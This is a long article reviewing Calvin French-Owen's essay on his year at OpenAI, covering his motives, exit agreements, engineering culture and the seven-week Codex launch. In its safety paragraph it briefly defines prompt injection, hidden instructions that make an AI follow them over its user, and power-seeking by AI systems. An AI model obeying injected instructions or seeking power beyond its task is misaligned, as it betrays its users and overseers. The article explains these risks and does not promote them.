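# Calvin French-Owen's "Reflections on OpenAI" (2025)

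## The author, the post and the dispute over his motives

*Reflections on OpenAI* is an essay by the software engineer Calvin French-Owen about his year at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He published it on his personal site, calv.info, on 15 July 2025, three weeks after leaving. It covers the company's working habits, the seven-week rush in which a small team built Codex, a programming product, and, much more briefly, the safety work he saw. Insiders seldom write about OpenAI in such detail, so readers had little to check the essay against, and many began by asking why he wrote it.

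French-Owen co-founded Segment, whose software collects data on what customers do on websites and in apps and sends it to a company's other tools. Twilio, a communications-software firm, bought Segment in 2020 for $3.2 billion. He joined OpenAI in May 2024 and first worked on an internal project similar to ChatGPT Connectors, the feature that links ChatGPT to outside services. He spent much of his last three months there working on Codex.

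Codex is a coding agent, an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps, running commands and editing files itself. OpenAI launched it inside ChatGPT in May 2025. The user describes a task, the agent works on it in its own cloud environment, and the user gets back a pull request (PR), a set of proposed code changes that someone reviews before merging them into the project. OpenAI has also used the name Codex for a 2021 model and a command-line tool, but the essay refers to the agent in ChatGPT.

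OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. When French-Owen joined, its stated goal was still artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but since launching ChatGPT in late 2022 it had also run one of the world's most popular consumer products. In November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. By June 2024 safety researchers were leaving, and a group of insiders had complained to the New York Times that OpenAI was putting profits and growth first, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounted.

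French-Owen opens by saying that he wrote the post because there was "a lot of smoke and noise" around OpenAI but few first-hand accounts of what working there felt like. His model was "Reflections on Palantir", in which Nabeel Qureshi looked back on the data-analysis company Palantir and what had made it special. That choice tilts the essay towards appreciation from the start. French-Owen also says that he will give away no trade secrets, that the views are his own, and that he is offering "my little window" into a big place.

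French-Owen says that there was no personal drama behind his departure and that he felt deeply conflicted about it. He had found it hard to go from founding his own company to being one of 3,000 employees, and he wanted a fresh start. Near the end of the post, he adds that he had been apprehensive about joining because it meant having a boss, and that he had kept the job fairly quiet in case it didn't suit him. He had hoped to build an intuition for how OpenAI trained its models, learn from good colleagues and launch a great product. He considers joining one of the best moves he ever made, and says he might return for the work.

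French-Owen discusses safety in a single paragraph, where he divides AI risks into practical and theoretical ones. His practical risks are hate speech, abuse, political manipulation, bio-weapons, self-harm and prompt injection. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. His theoretical risks are an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly become more capable by improving AI systems, and power-seeking, in which an AI system pursues resources or influence beyond what its task and its overseers allow. He saw the practical risks getting more attention.

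### How the post spread

The essay reached most of its first readers through Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers and startup founders. Ten hours after posting, it had 405 points and 222 comments, according to a snapshot on frontpage, a site that copies the forum's threads. The same day, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) recommended the essay in a link post, also titled *Reflections on OpenAI*, for details of OpenAI's internal culture that he had not seen elsewhere.

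TechCrunch, Business Insider and other outlets then covered the essay. Several presented it as an exposé, with headlines such as Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* and Futurism's *Moved Fast and Broke Things*. On the forum, however, the most common complaint was that French-Owen had been far too kind.

Some of the coverage is unreliable. According to NDTV's *Pretty Workable* (2025), French-Owen said he left because he was exhausted and wanted to lead rather than follow. The essay describes punishing hours on Codex, and he may well have been tired, but he never gives exhaustion as a reason for leaving. The same article calls prompt injection "quick injection". According to Entrepreneur's *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*, he claimed that Codex reached 630,000 engineers in under two months, but his figure is for public pull requests.

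### The puff-piece objection

The first commenter in the frontpage snapshot called the essay "too good to be true" and wondered whether someone had planted it to help OpenAI recruit after Meta had hired away some of its best people. A second reader thought French-Owen thanked 31 colleagues by name at the end because he wanted to stay on good terms with people. Someone replied that he hadn't minded offending Microsoft, whose cloud services he treats with some scorn. Another commenter thought he almost certainly still held equity, which gains value as OpenAI does. A user named pyman wrote more than once that the essay read more like a "puff piece" than an honest reflection.

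A commenter, harmonic18374, made the fullest version of the case, arguing that publicly criticizing an employer can only harm a career and that praise can only help it. The commenter added that French-Owen might well found another company, for which he would want funding and connections, and that the money he had already made did not remove these incentives. He may also go back to OpenAI, according to the essay, which gives him another reason to stay welcome there.

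One commenter also accused him of leaving "mere days" after his vesting cliff. The cliff is the date, usually a year after joining, when the first portion of an employee's equity becomes theirs to keep. Going by the dates in the essay, the gap was between three and eight weeks. A twelve-month cliff is plausible, since Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) relays a report that OpenAI cut the wait for new hires from twelve months to six only in April 2025. But his cliff would then have fallen in May 2025, the month Codex launched, and the launch would explain the timing equally well. Another commenter replied that a company that wants a longer commitment can set a longer cliff. The timing has little bearing on whether he described OpenAI accurately.

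People who knew French-Owen defended him. A former Segment colleague, m00x, wrote that he had worked with the same intensity there, picking the hardest problem he could find, and had very little ego. The colleague also guessed that the sale of Segment had brought him hundreds of millions of dollars, which would make an OpenAI vesting date a small matter. Another acquaintance called him one of the most authentic people they had worked with in tech. These accounts are useful evidence of whether the long hours were in character, but weaker evidence of his candour about OpenAI, because neither person claimed to have seen him at work there.

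Commenters also disagreed about how unusual the tone was. One thought it rare for a former employee to put a positive spin on a job. Another replied that most such posts are too positive, and that few people notice because dull posts don't circulate. If the second commenter is right, readers can infer very little about French-Owen's motives from the essay's warmth, since he would have written much the same farewell whether he was contented or calculating.

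### OpenAI's exit agreements

The bluntest explanation in the thread came from a commenter who wrote that former staff praise OpenAI because they lose all their vested equity if they don't. That would have been close to the truth fourteen months earlier.

In May 2024, the month French-Owen joined OpenAI, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen the company's non-disparagement agreement for departing employees, and Willison (2024) reproduced the central passage. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

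Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* prints the statement. Vox then obtained company documents signed by Altman and other senior executives. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* noted that these suggested he had known.

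On 23 May 2024 OpenAI backed down and told former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It released them from the promise not to criticise, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had made the same promise to them. It also said it would remove the clause from future exit papers. If it did so, the standard papers no longer contained the clause when French-Owen left a year later. He does not mention what he signed.

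Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange. They depend largely on tender offers, which are sales the company arranges for current and former staff. The company can therefore put pressure on a critic by excluding them from these sales, without cancelling any of their equity. In June 2024 OpenAI announced that current and former employees would have the same sales limit, according to Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), a repost of a CNBC report. Five senators wanted more, and in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* that July they asked the company to give up any power to keep employees who raised concerns out of tender offers. NDTV reported that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied with a pledge not to enforce non-disparagement agreements except in specific cases. On tender offers, his reply repeated the assurance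 that OpenAI did not cancel vested equity, which did not address the senators' request.

Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, described the next large sale, in which the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share. OpenAI had dropped earlier terms that penalised people who joined competitors. Each seller could cash out up to $10 million, but if too many wanted to sell, current staff came first, and OpenAI guaranteed former staff only $2 million each. Sellers also had to have received their stock more than two years before. If OpenAI kept the two-year condition, French-Owen could not have sold anything until the middle of 2026 at the earliest. He therefore probably could not yet sell any stake he held when he wrote the post, and what he could get for it depended on OpenAI's later decisions.

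The same question came up in the comments under his essay. The commenter tedsanders, who said he worked at OpenAI, called the old clause a big mistake. He said the company had never enforced it and had since removed it, so French-Owen was probably not writing to protect his equity from confiscation. The essayist gwern objected that, as far as he had heard, the limits on tender offers still applied, and asked what equity was worth if its owner couldn't sell it. Tedsanders answered that those limits were "also fixed". When asked whether people could now sell to any buyer outside the tender windows, he said no, "that's still the same." By his account, the threat that Piper described was gone, but OpenAI still decided when former employees could sell their equity.

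Some former employees still spoke out. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, declared that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff, as Fortune (2025) reported. Markov by then worked for a competitor, Anthropic, and needed OpenAI's goodwill less than a founder between companies would.

### What the incentives do to the evidence

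French-Owen had reasons to be pleasant about OpenAI, though nobody has shown that he was obliged to be. Calling its people well-meaning adds little, because a man who wanted to stay on good terms with the company would say so whether or not it was true. But the same motive gave him no reason to volunteer that the company had no roadmap for the next quarter when he arrived, that its main backend had become "a bit of a dumping ground", or that most of its safety work goes unpublished and OpenAI should do more about that. These passages contradict a commenter in a later copy of the Hacker News thread, who complained that the essay mentions "not a single bad thing", and newspapers easily built stories of chaos out of them.

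This defence has a limit. Silicon Valley readily forgives untidy code and missing plans in a fast-growing company, so admitting them does a writer little harm and makes his praise more believable. Accusing OpenAI of serious misconduct would have harmed him a great deal. His small criticisms therefore deserve belief, but the absence of large ones is poor evidence that there was nothing serious to report.

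Some of French-Owen's praise would prove little even if it were sincere. He writes that everyone he met at OpenAI was "actually trying to do the right thing". One reader answered that the same is true at almost every company that ends up making morally questionable decisions, because good people rationalise. His motives hardly matter when he praises OpenAI for making AI widely available, because anyone can compare the companies' terms of access. He points out that anyone can use ChatGPT and that most models soon become available to outside developers. A commenter objected that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic and Google, made developers verify their identity before using its most advanced models.

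In August 2025, French-Owen published a long, admiring post on calv.info about Claude Code, Anthropic's rival to the product he had helped build, which suggests he was not trying to please OpenAI. But he also conceded part of the charge in a footnote, where he praised OpenAI's own command-line tool and described his opinion of his former employer as "admittedly biased".

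## How OpenAI worked from day to day

When French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024, it had a little over 1,000 employees. A year later it had more than 3,000, and he was in the top 30% by length of service. He writes that nearly everyone in leadership was doing a drastically different job from the one they had done two or three years before.

French-Owen writes that "everything breaks" when a company grows that fast, including internal communication, reporting lines, hiring and the way it ships products. He also warns against generalising, since some teams sprinted all the time, some monitored long training runs, and others kept a steady pace. Research, product engineering and sales worked on very different timetables. His details come mostly from the engineering side, where he worked.

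Outside counts agree with his. Palazzolo and Muppidi's *OpenAI*, an org chart on the technology news site The Information, put the headcount at more than 3,000 in November 2025. Palazzolo's July 2026 update gave roughly 4,500, the latest figure available. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) relayed a report that the company planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of 2026.

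Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, has since confirmed some of the disorder. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, he said the company had "a lot of management debt" a couple of years earlier, roughly when French-Owen arrived. Brockman added that OpenAI had since done the hard work of growing up. His admission is stronger evidence than his claim of improvement, since any company president would say the company had improved.

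### Slack, prototypes and missing plans

Everything at OpenAI ran on Slack, a workplace messaging service. French-Owen received about ten emails during his time there. He found Slack workable once he had chosen his channels and notifications carefully, but thought it would badly distract anyone who hadn't. Commenters on Hacker News replied that most technology companies founded in the past decade work this way.

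Altman was less content with Slack. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Slams Slack for Creating ‘Fake Work’* quotes him as saying that it is better than email, but that he dreads the first hour of the morning and the last before bed, when he deals with an "explosion" of messages. IBTimes UK dates the remark to November 2025 and notes that within a month he had hired Slack's chief executive, Denise Dresser, to run sales to businesses.

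OpenAI staff later used an email address to report bureaucratic bottlenecks in the hope that Altman would clear them at once, according to *When OpenAI employees have a problem, they email this special address* (Forlini, 2026). That fits French-Owen's remarks that there were "no absentee leaders" and that top executives regularly joined in on Slack. It also suggests that OpenAI had become more bureaucratic since he worked there.

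Soon after joining, French-Owen asked about the roadmap for the next quarter and was told there wasn't one, though there was by the time he left. He explains that nobody can tell in advance which research ideas will work, so researchers try many of them in small experiments, changing the algorithms or the mix of training data. Promising results go into a bigger training run. At the largest scale, the work becomes an engineering problem, with people debugging odd failures across a huge system of computers. Willison picked out this passage as a rare look at how improvements get into large models.

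The leader of the Codex team told French-Owen to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". Researchers mostly chose their own problems, so people usually got something studied by interesting a researcher in it. French-Owen acknowledges that, as a result, work considered boring or already solved probably didn't get done. One commenter thought this could become a serious weakness for the company. French-Owen considered good research managers, who could see how separate projects might fit into one larger model, hugely valuable and very scarce. There was no roadmap, so much of the planning presumably fell to them.

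A few engineers would start a prototype without asking permission, and a team would form around it if it looked promising. Unrelated groups often had the same idea, and three or four versions of Codex existed before the company decided to launch one. When the Codex team needed experienced ChatGPT engineers, it asked their managers and had two the next day. After demand for the first batch of company merchandise brought down the online shop, employees circulated an internal post on how to send orders straight to the server.

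French-Owen admired how quickly the whole company could change direction, and thought Google had lost that ability. Later events support his view of OpenAI. Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times investigation reprinted in The Irish Times. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems.

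A commenter wrote that some people feel rudderless without a roadmap, and that constant changes of direction can mean the executives have no consistent vision. French-Owen mentions nobody who struggled in this way. He had founded a company and was used to finding his own work, so he was well placed to enjoy the freedom and less likely to notice colleagues who disliked it.

### The same habits in the code

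OpenAI kept its code in one giant repository, mostly in Python, with some services in Rust and Go. The repository held both libraries that Google veterans had built to handle heavy traffic and throwaway notebooks by people fresh from their doctorates, and nobody enforced a common style across the company. The team that was going to do the work usually decided how to do it, and no central committee planned the software.

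This saved time at the start but produced a lot of duplication. French-Owen saw about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing task queues or running agent loops, in which an AI system repeatedly acts and looks at the result. Too much had accumulated in sa-server, the large program that did most of the backend work. The automatic checks on the main version of the code failed more often than he expected, and tests could take about 30 minutes on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, even when engineers ran them in parallel. He blames rapid hiring and a shortage of tools, and says that internal teams were working hard to fix the problems.

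So many engineers had moved to OpenAI from Meta that parts of the infrastructure reminded French-Owen of Meta's. OpenAI had built its own version of TAO, Meta's system for storing its network of users and their connections. ChatGPT had also influenced the code, much of which treated everything as a message in a conversation.

OpenAI also built a lot in-house because French-Owen and his colleagues found gaps in Azure, the Microsoft cloud service it ran on. He trusted only three Azure services. One was the database CosmosDB, and a commenter replied that everyone they knew who had used it ended up rewriting their code. French-Owen considered Azure's access controls far too limited, but another commenter saw nothing wrong with them. His verdict on Azure is one engineer's opinion. His account of the repository is harder to test because few outsiders have seen it, but the failings he lists are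 ordinary for a company that had tripled in size.

### Who gets the GPUs

French-Owen writes that nearly every cost at OpenAI was "a rounding error" compared with the cost of GPUs. He says a niche Codex feature cost as much in GPUs as the entire infrastructure of Segment, which handled a decent share of internet traffic. He doesn't name the feature or give the sum, so outsiders can't check the comparison. The order of magnitude is believable, since Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had trained its Astra model on more than 100,000 GPUs.

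The cost of GPUs also limits the freedom he describes. An engineer can start a prototype with a few colleagues and some spare time, but a researcher whose small experiment succeeds needs many GPUs for the next step, and someone senior has to approve their use.

By early 2026 this had become a source of conflict. The Irish Times reported, from interviews with ten current and former employees, that researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits. Those who worked on anything other than large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, often got none, or too few to test their ideas. One former senior employee felt like "a second-class citizen". Jerry Tworek, who had led the work on reasoning models, left that January after seven years. He had wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned. People close to him said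 leadership turned down his requests for computing power and staff. Others familiar with the dispute said the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the existing architecture was more promising.

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this picture. He told the newspaper that long-term research still took most of OpenAI's computing power and investment, with "hundreds of bottom-up projects" under way. The introduction to Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview with Chen, refers to his ranking of 300 internal projects in a lab of 500 people. This is evidence for both sides, since researchers with that many projects clearly had room to follow their own ideas, but a project ranked near the bottom was unlikely to get much computing power.

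French-Owen doesn't mention this kind of rationing. He worked on a product that leadership already wanted, so he may have seen little rationing himself. The rationing may also have become stricter after he left.

His description of OpenAI's ambitions went out of date sooner. He found a company that wanted to compete in dozens of areas at once, including hardware, image generation, coding agents and others it had not announced, and he called it a good place to pursue an idea. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told staff that they could not let themselves be "distracted by side quests", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Peers, in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*, described this as the end of an "everything everywhere all at once" strategy. OpenAI cancelled Sora, its video generator,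 and Brockman told Stratechery that the company was so short of computing power that it had to cut projects. A few weeks after her warning, however, Simo announced that OpenAI was buying a talk show, as Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) noted.

### Secrecy and Twitter

French-Owen could not tell outsiders in detail what he was working on. OpenAI divided its staff among several Slack workspaces with different permissions, and it guarded figures on its revenue and rate of spending even more closely. He attributes the secrecy to outside scrutiny. Some Twitter users ran bots that looked for signs of new features, and people he met had already made up their minds about the company.

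The secrecy worked badly. French-Owen regularly read news in the press before OpenAI had announced it to staff. Leaks continued after he left. The Wall Street Journal saw Simo's remarks to an all-hands meeting, and Axios reviewed the memo in which she told employees about her medical leave. But both were addressed to staff, so neither shows that reporters were still getting news before employees did.

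OpenAI watched Twitter closely. French-Owen thought that if someone's post about the company went viral, an employee would probably read it and consider it. A friend of his joked that the company "runs on twitter vibes". French-Owen partly agreed, since OpenAI sells to consumers, but said it also tracked usage, growth and retention. Thubron went further in *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*, concluding that viral trends seemed to have a big influence on future products. French-Owen gives no example of a product that OpenAI built or changed because of a post.

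Some readers found OpenAI's close reading of social media sinister. One argued that it gives former employees another reason to be polite. Another replied that every technology company does it, and that Amazon has a team that looks for leaks by employees and their families. The practice French-Owen describes is closer to market research.

### From Los Alamos to a consumer company

French-Owen compares the early OpenAI to Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that developed the atomic bomb, because it was a group of scientists and tinkerers working at the edge of what anyone knew. He says this group "accidentally" produced the most viral consumer app in history, and later wanted to sell to governments and large companies as well. Each stage brought in people with different goals. He thinks those who had been there longest were more likely to see OpenAI as a research lab or a nonprofit working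 for the public good.

More than two-thirds of the staff in mid-2025 had joined within about the past year, long after ChatGPT's launch, so if he is right, people with the older view were a shrinking minority. Tworek's departure fits this. He joined years before ChatGPT existed and left to pursue "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". Brockman fits less well. Nobody has been at OpenAI longer, yet he defended the cancellation of Sora and the narrower focus. However, he did so in the language of the original mission, and may see no conflict between that mission and the narrower focus.

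### Merit, good intentions and access

French-Owen calls OpenAI "very meritocratic". He says it had historically promoted people mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out, and that many capable leaders were poor at presenting to the whole company or at office politics. Several Hacker News readers were suspicious of the word "meritocratic". One said that companies that call themselves flat or meritocratic often have invisible structures that favour the majority, and cited Valve, a games company famous for having no formal hierarchy, where two employees compared the workplace to *Lord of the Flies*. Another argued that without a visible structure, a few people at the top hold power without accountability.

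There is some evidence for this at OpenAI. Palazzolo notes that some key players do not appear near the top of the org chart. Brockman told Stratechery that the boardroom crisis of November 2023 grew out of interpersonal tensions that the company had failed to deal with. A person familiar with OpenAI's research told The Irish Times that work outside the central teams "becomes increasingly political". French-Owen, who had been at OpenAI for a year on teams he liked, claims only that politics mattered less there than at other companies, and nobody has made that comparison properly.

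Asirvatham and Mokski's *The future of the firm* gives the clearest example of early promotion, but as a joke. The two OpenAI employees write that they began managing their own teams at twenty-four, then add that this is less impressive "once you meet our teams". Their essay is about AI joining the org chart, so the teams are apparently made up largely of AI agents.

French-Owen qualifies the claim in a footnote. He saw a "slight phase change", with OpenAI hiring more of its senior leaders from outside, and he generally approved. OpenAI had already announced that Simo would come from the grocery-delivery company Instacart to run applications, although she had spent the previous year on OpenAI's board. Dresser later joined from Slack. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, listed several more, including ServiceNow's marketing chief and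 the head of Google Cloud's partner programmes. These people may be excellent, but they did not rise by having good ideas inside OpenAI, so their hiring fits the footnote better than the main text.

French-Owen's remark that everyone he met was trying to do the right thing drew more replies than almost anything else in the essay. Commenters argued that good people rationalise, and that personal motives are the wrong thing to look at. One quoted Jonathan Nightingale, formerly of the browser maker Mozilla, who wrote that he knew plenty of great people at Google and still thought the company had deliberately undermined Mozilla. He advised watching "the behaviour of the organism as a whole". Another commenter explained that a company can behave badly without anyone lower down intending harm, because its leaders can promote the people whose rationalisations suit them.

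The argument is sound, but it shows only that French-Owen's impression of his colleagues can't establish whether OpenAI behaved well or badly. The company's decisions are better evidence. The economist Tom Cunningham, an employee who objected to those decisions, left in 2025. The Irish Times reported that he suggested OpenAI was moving away from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

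French-Owen most appreciated that OpenAI "walks the walk" in sharing the benefits of AI. People could use ChatGPT without logging in, and OpenAI did not reserve its best models for companies with annual contracts.

The commenter who objected to OpenAI's identity checks on developers thought French-Owen should have compared OpenAI with Anthropic and Google rather than with an imagined world in which companies kept advanced AI to themselves. The same commenter complained that OpenAI hid its models' chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers, while Anthropic showed it. Someone else pointed out that free users supply OpenAI with data for improving its models.

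These objections do not refute most of his claim. The checks applied to developers, not to the far larger number of people who used ChatGPT. Hiding the reasoning makes a model harder to study but does not stop anyone from using it. A company can gain from its users' data and still give them something useful. The critics are right, however, that OpenAI's rivals also offered their models to the public, so wide access was no longer a virtue unique to OpenAI.

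In September 2026, Brockman told Stratechery that ChatGPT had a billion users and that it was important that a few labs not keep advanced capabilities to themselves forever. Yet OpenAI had itself introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme for models with strong hacking skills. Brockman said the instinct to restrict such models had made the people defending computer systems lose valuable time.

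## Building Codex in seven weeks

In November 2024, OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent during 2025. By February, its staff were getting good results from several internal prototypes, and other companies were releasing products for "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and have an AI write it. French-Owen recalls that he and his colleagues felt pressure to launch their own coding agent.

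French-Owen cut short his paternity leave to help build Codex. A week after he came back, two teams merged a little chaotically and the sprint began. Codex launched on 16 May 2025, seven weeks after the first lines of code, so the work must have started around the end of March.

The team had about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in marketing and sales, and a product manager. Most were senior and needed little direction, and French-Owen thinks a different group would have failed. He lists what they built:

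- a system for running each task in a container, an isolated computing environment
- faster downloading of users' code
- a custom model fine-tuned for editing code
- support for git, the tool programmers use to track changes
- a new area of ChatGPT for the product
- internet access for the agent

The night before the launch, five team members stayed up until 4 a.m. deploying OpenAI's main backend program, which took hours. They returned to the office for the 8 a.m. announcement and livestream. When they switched Codex on, traffic came immediately. French-Owen had never seen a product gain so many users just by appearing in a sidebar. He had spent his career selling software to companies, and it took him a while to get used to colleagues who measured everything in individual subscriptions.

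He writes that he has never seen an organisation of any size go from an idea to a "freely available product" so quickly. "Freely available" overstates the access at launch. *Your Robot Dev Team*, DeepLearning.AI's report on the launch, describes a preview for subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro, Enterprise and Team plans, with Plus and Edu to follow.

Two of his teammates, the researcher Hanson Wang and the product lead Alexander Embiricos, told parts of the same story in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Codex Team*. Embiricos said that at 1 a.m. before the launch, the team had been stuck for hours on a broken animation. An engineer described the bug to Codex and ran the request four times. Only the fourth attempt fixed it. Embiricos also said the team chose the project's code name, WHAM, because an agent could easily search the code for it. French-Owen ends his essay with the word "Wham"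 but doesn't explain it.

Neither of them mentioned the seven weeks or the size of the team, so we have only French-Owen's word for those details. His dates do fit the results of a search for pull requests by coding agents, which Willison (2025) described in *aavetis/PRarena*. The earliest he found from Codex dated from 23 April, almost four weeks into the sprint, though he considered such pull request dates a little questionable.

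The seven weeks don't include most of the research. Wang said the Codex model was OpenAI's existing o3 model with extra reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. O3 was excellent at programming competitions but often wrote code that a professional would not accept. The extra training taught it to match a project's style, test its work and describe its changes properly. The researchers had to create realistic practice environments for this training, and real projects are messy. Embiricos, for example, offered the code of his former startup but admitted that it had no unit tests, the small automatic checks that an agent uses to verify its work.

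French-Owen acknowledges this in a footnote that thanks the teams whose earlier work made the product possible. The o3 model and a place in ChatGPT's sidebar explain the launch at least as well as the team's pace does, and a small company would have had neither. This weakens the conclusion that a startup founder on Hacker News drew from the essay, that small companies had lost their advantage in speed.

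### Handing over the task

Most coding tools of the time kept the programmer involved throughout. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, let users accept or reject changes as they appeared. Claude Code, which runs in a terminal (the text window where programmers type commands), let users follow the agent's plan as it worked. Anthropic had released Claude Code in late February 2025, and Every's *OpenAI has some catching up to do* called it a bold bet to bypass the code editor.

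The Codex team bet that users would eventually treat a coding agent like a colleague, handing it a task and coming back to a pull request. Because the agent worked alone in the cloud, the user could start many tasks at once and compare the results. In August 2025 French-Owen called this the "killer feature" bet.

The team wanted the agent to work without users steering it. French-Owen explained in the same post that the model was good at recovering from its own mistakes and wrote much better code on a "longer leash". But people have little reason to trust an agent they can't watch, so the team showed users the commands it had run and its test results. He later thought Claude Code solved this problem better with its to-do list, which is far easier to read than a string of terminal commands.

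Embiricos told Sequoia Capital that many of the people who tried Codex before its launch did not find it very useful, which French-Owen does not mention. OpenAI's own staff got more from similar tools because they tried all sorts of tasks, sometimes several times over, and kept whatever worked. The team therefore redesigned the introduction to Codex so that newcomers would run many tasks in parallel.

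French-Owen admits that the design was "a bit of a gamble". In July 2025 he wrote that the models were good but not great, and could work for minutes at a time but not yet for hours. His teammates described tasks of up to 30 minutes. Wang said that the model sometimes ran for half an hour and then returned a message that it didn't have enough time. Users could also need 10 or 20 minutes to describe an hour's work properly.

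### Forecasting the GPUs

Before the launch the team had to estimate how many GPUs Codex would need. The obvious method is to measure how much work one GPU can do and divide the expected demand by that. French-Owen learned to start instead from the response times the product required: how soon the first token must appear, how many tokens the answer needs, and how long the whole answer may take. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.)

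The order matters because a GPU that serves many requests at once produces more text in total but makes each user wait longer. In an invented example, a GPU can handle 40 requests at once, but only 10 at an acceptable speed. A thousand simultaneous requests then need 100 GPUs, but a planner who worked from the maximum would provide only 25. French-Owen adds that each new version of a model can change the pattern of demand wildly, so the team couldn't rely on a single calculation. He doesn't say how accurate the forecast was.

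### What 630,000 pull requests measure

French-Owen cites the 630,000 public pull requests that Codex generated in the 53 days after its launch as evidence of its success. That is about 12,000 a day or, by his calculation, about 78,000 for each of the team's eight or so engineers.

The figure of 78,000 measures how much other people used the product for each engineer who built it, not how much code those engineers wrote. One Hacker News commenter in the frontpage copy took it as the engineers' own output, joked that AI must have written 99.99% of the code, and then posted a correction. The figure also overstates the engineers' impact a little, since dividing by all 17 members of the team would have given 37,000.

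Far fewer people probably opened these requests than the 630,000 engineers Entrepreneur mistakenly reported, since one enthusiast can open many. Wang said the heaviest users inside OpenAI produced more than ten a day.

The count came from PRarena, a public project that searches the code-hosting site GitHub every three hours for pull requests by coding agents. PRarena tracks both the number opened and the number merged, and French-Owen's word "generated" suggests he used the number opened. In a similar search on 1 October 2025, Willison found 1.9 million pull requests from Codex, of which people had merged 1.6 million, or 84%. At that rate, people would have merged about 530,000 of French-Owen's 630,000. Neither count covers private projects, so the full total was higher.

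A high merge rate is weaker evidence of quality than it seems. LogicStar, which runs another tracker, warns that Codex opens a pull request only after a person has approved the change, whereas GitHub's Copilot agent opens drafts without asking. Codex users can therefore discard bad work before trackers count it. A merged request may also be a one-line fix to a hobby project, accepted with little review.

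Later studies comparing the agents had mixed results. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents, nearly two-thirds of them from Codex. People merged 83% of those from Codex, 65% from Cursor and 59% from Claude Code. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), the estimated odds of a merge were nearly twice as high for Claude's requests as for Codex's, although the difference was not statistically significant. Sarro (2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests from five agents and found that the type of task strongly influenced whether people accepted them, so an agent that mostly gets easy jobs will look better than one that gets hard ones. The evidence supports French-Owen's claim that people used Codex heavily, but it doesn't establish that Codex wrote better code than its rivals.

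### The hours

French-Owen says he hadn't worked so hard in nearly a decade. He was up until 11 or midnight most nights, woke with his newborn at 5:30, was on his way back to the office at 7, and worked most weekends. The work reminded him of Y Combinator, the startup programme Segment had gone through. He counts the launch among the highlights of his career. At the end of the essay he thanks Leah for taking on most of the childcare.

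Gizmodo's *An Engineer’s Diary Reveals the Human Cost* dwelt on this schedule and then suggested that the 630,000 pull requests partly justified the sacrifice. The number of pull requests can't show this, because people might have used Codex just as much if OpenAI had launched it a month later and given the team more time to sleep. French-Owen believed that "every week counted", but he doesn't say what OpenAI would have lost by waiting.

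Readers on Hacker News were harsher. Several objected that he had put a product ahead of his baby, and one pointed out that someone else had done the hard work at home. Another accused him of choosing to work 16 or 17 hours a day, seven days a week, when he was already rich. That overstates the hours, since he wrote that he worked most nights and most weekends. But his wealth does matter, because he could easily have refused to come back early, and an engineer who depended on the salary might have found it harder. He doesn't say whether anyone asked him to return.

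Others argued about burnout. One commenter estimated that the schedule left about five hours for sleep, and said hardly anyone can do their best work on that for long. Another, tptacek, agreed that nobody could keep it up, but thought it manageable a couple of times in a career. He knew people who had been through such sprints at OpenAI and "came out of it energized". Some argued that people burn out more from a lack of control or progress than from long hours, which would help explain why French-Owen remembers the sprint so fondly. Someone else replied that enjoying your work is "not a vaccine against burnout", because people who love it find it harder to stop. A reader who liked such sprints admitted needing almost as long to recover as the sprint had lasted.

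These are mostly personal stories, and people who fared badly have less reason to tell theirs. French-Owen speaks only for himself. None of the other 16 members of the team has described how the seven weeks affected them, and Wang and Embiricos told the late night before the launch as a funny story.

### After the launch

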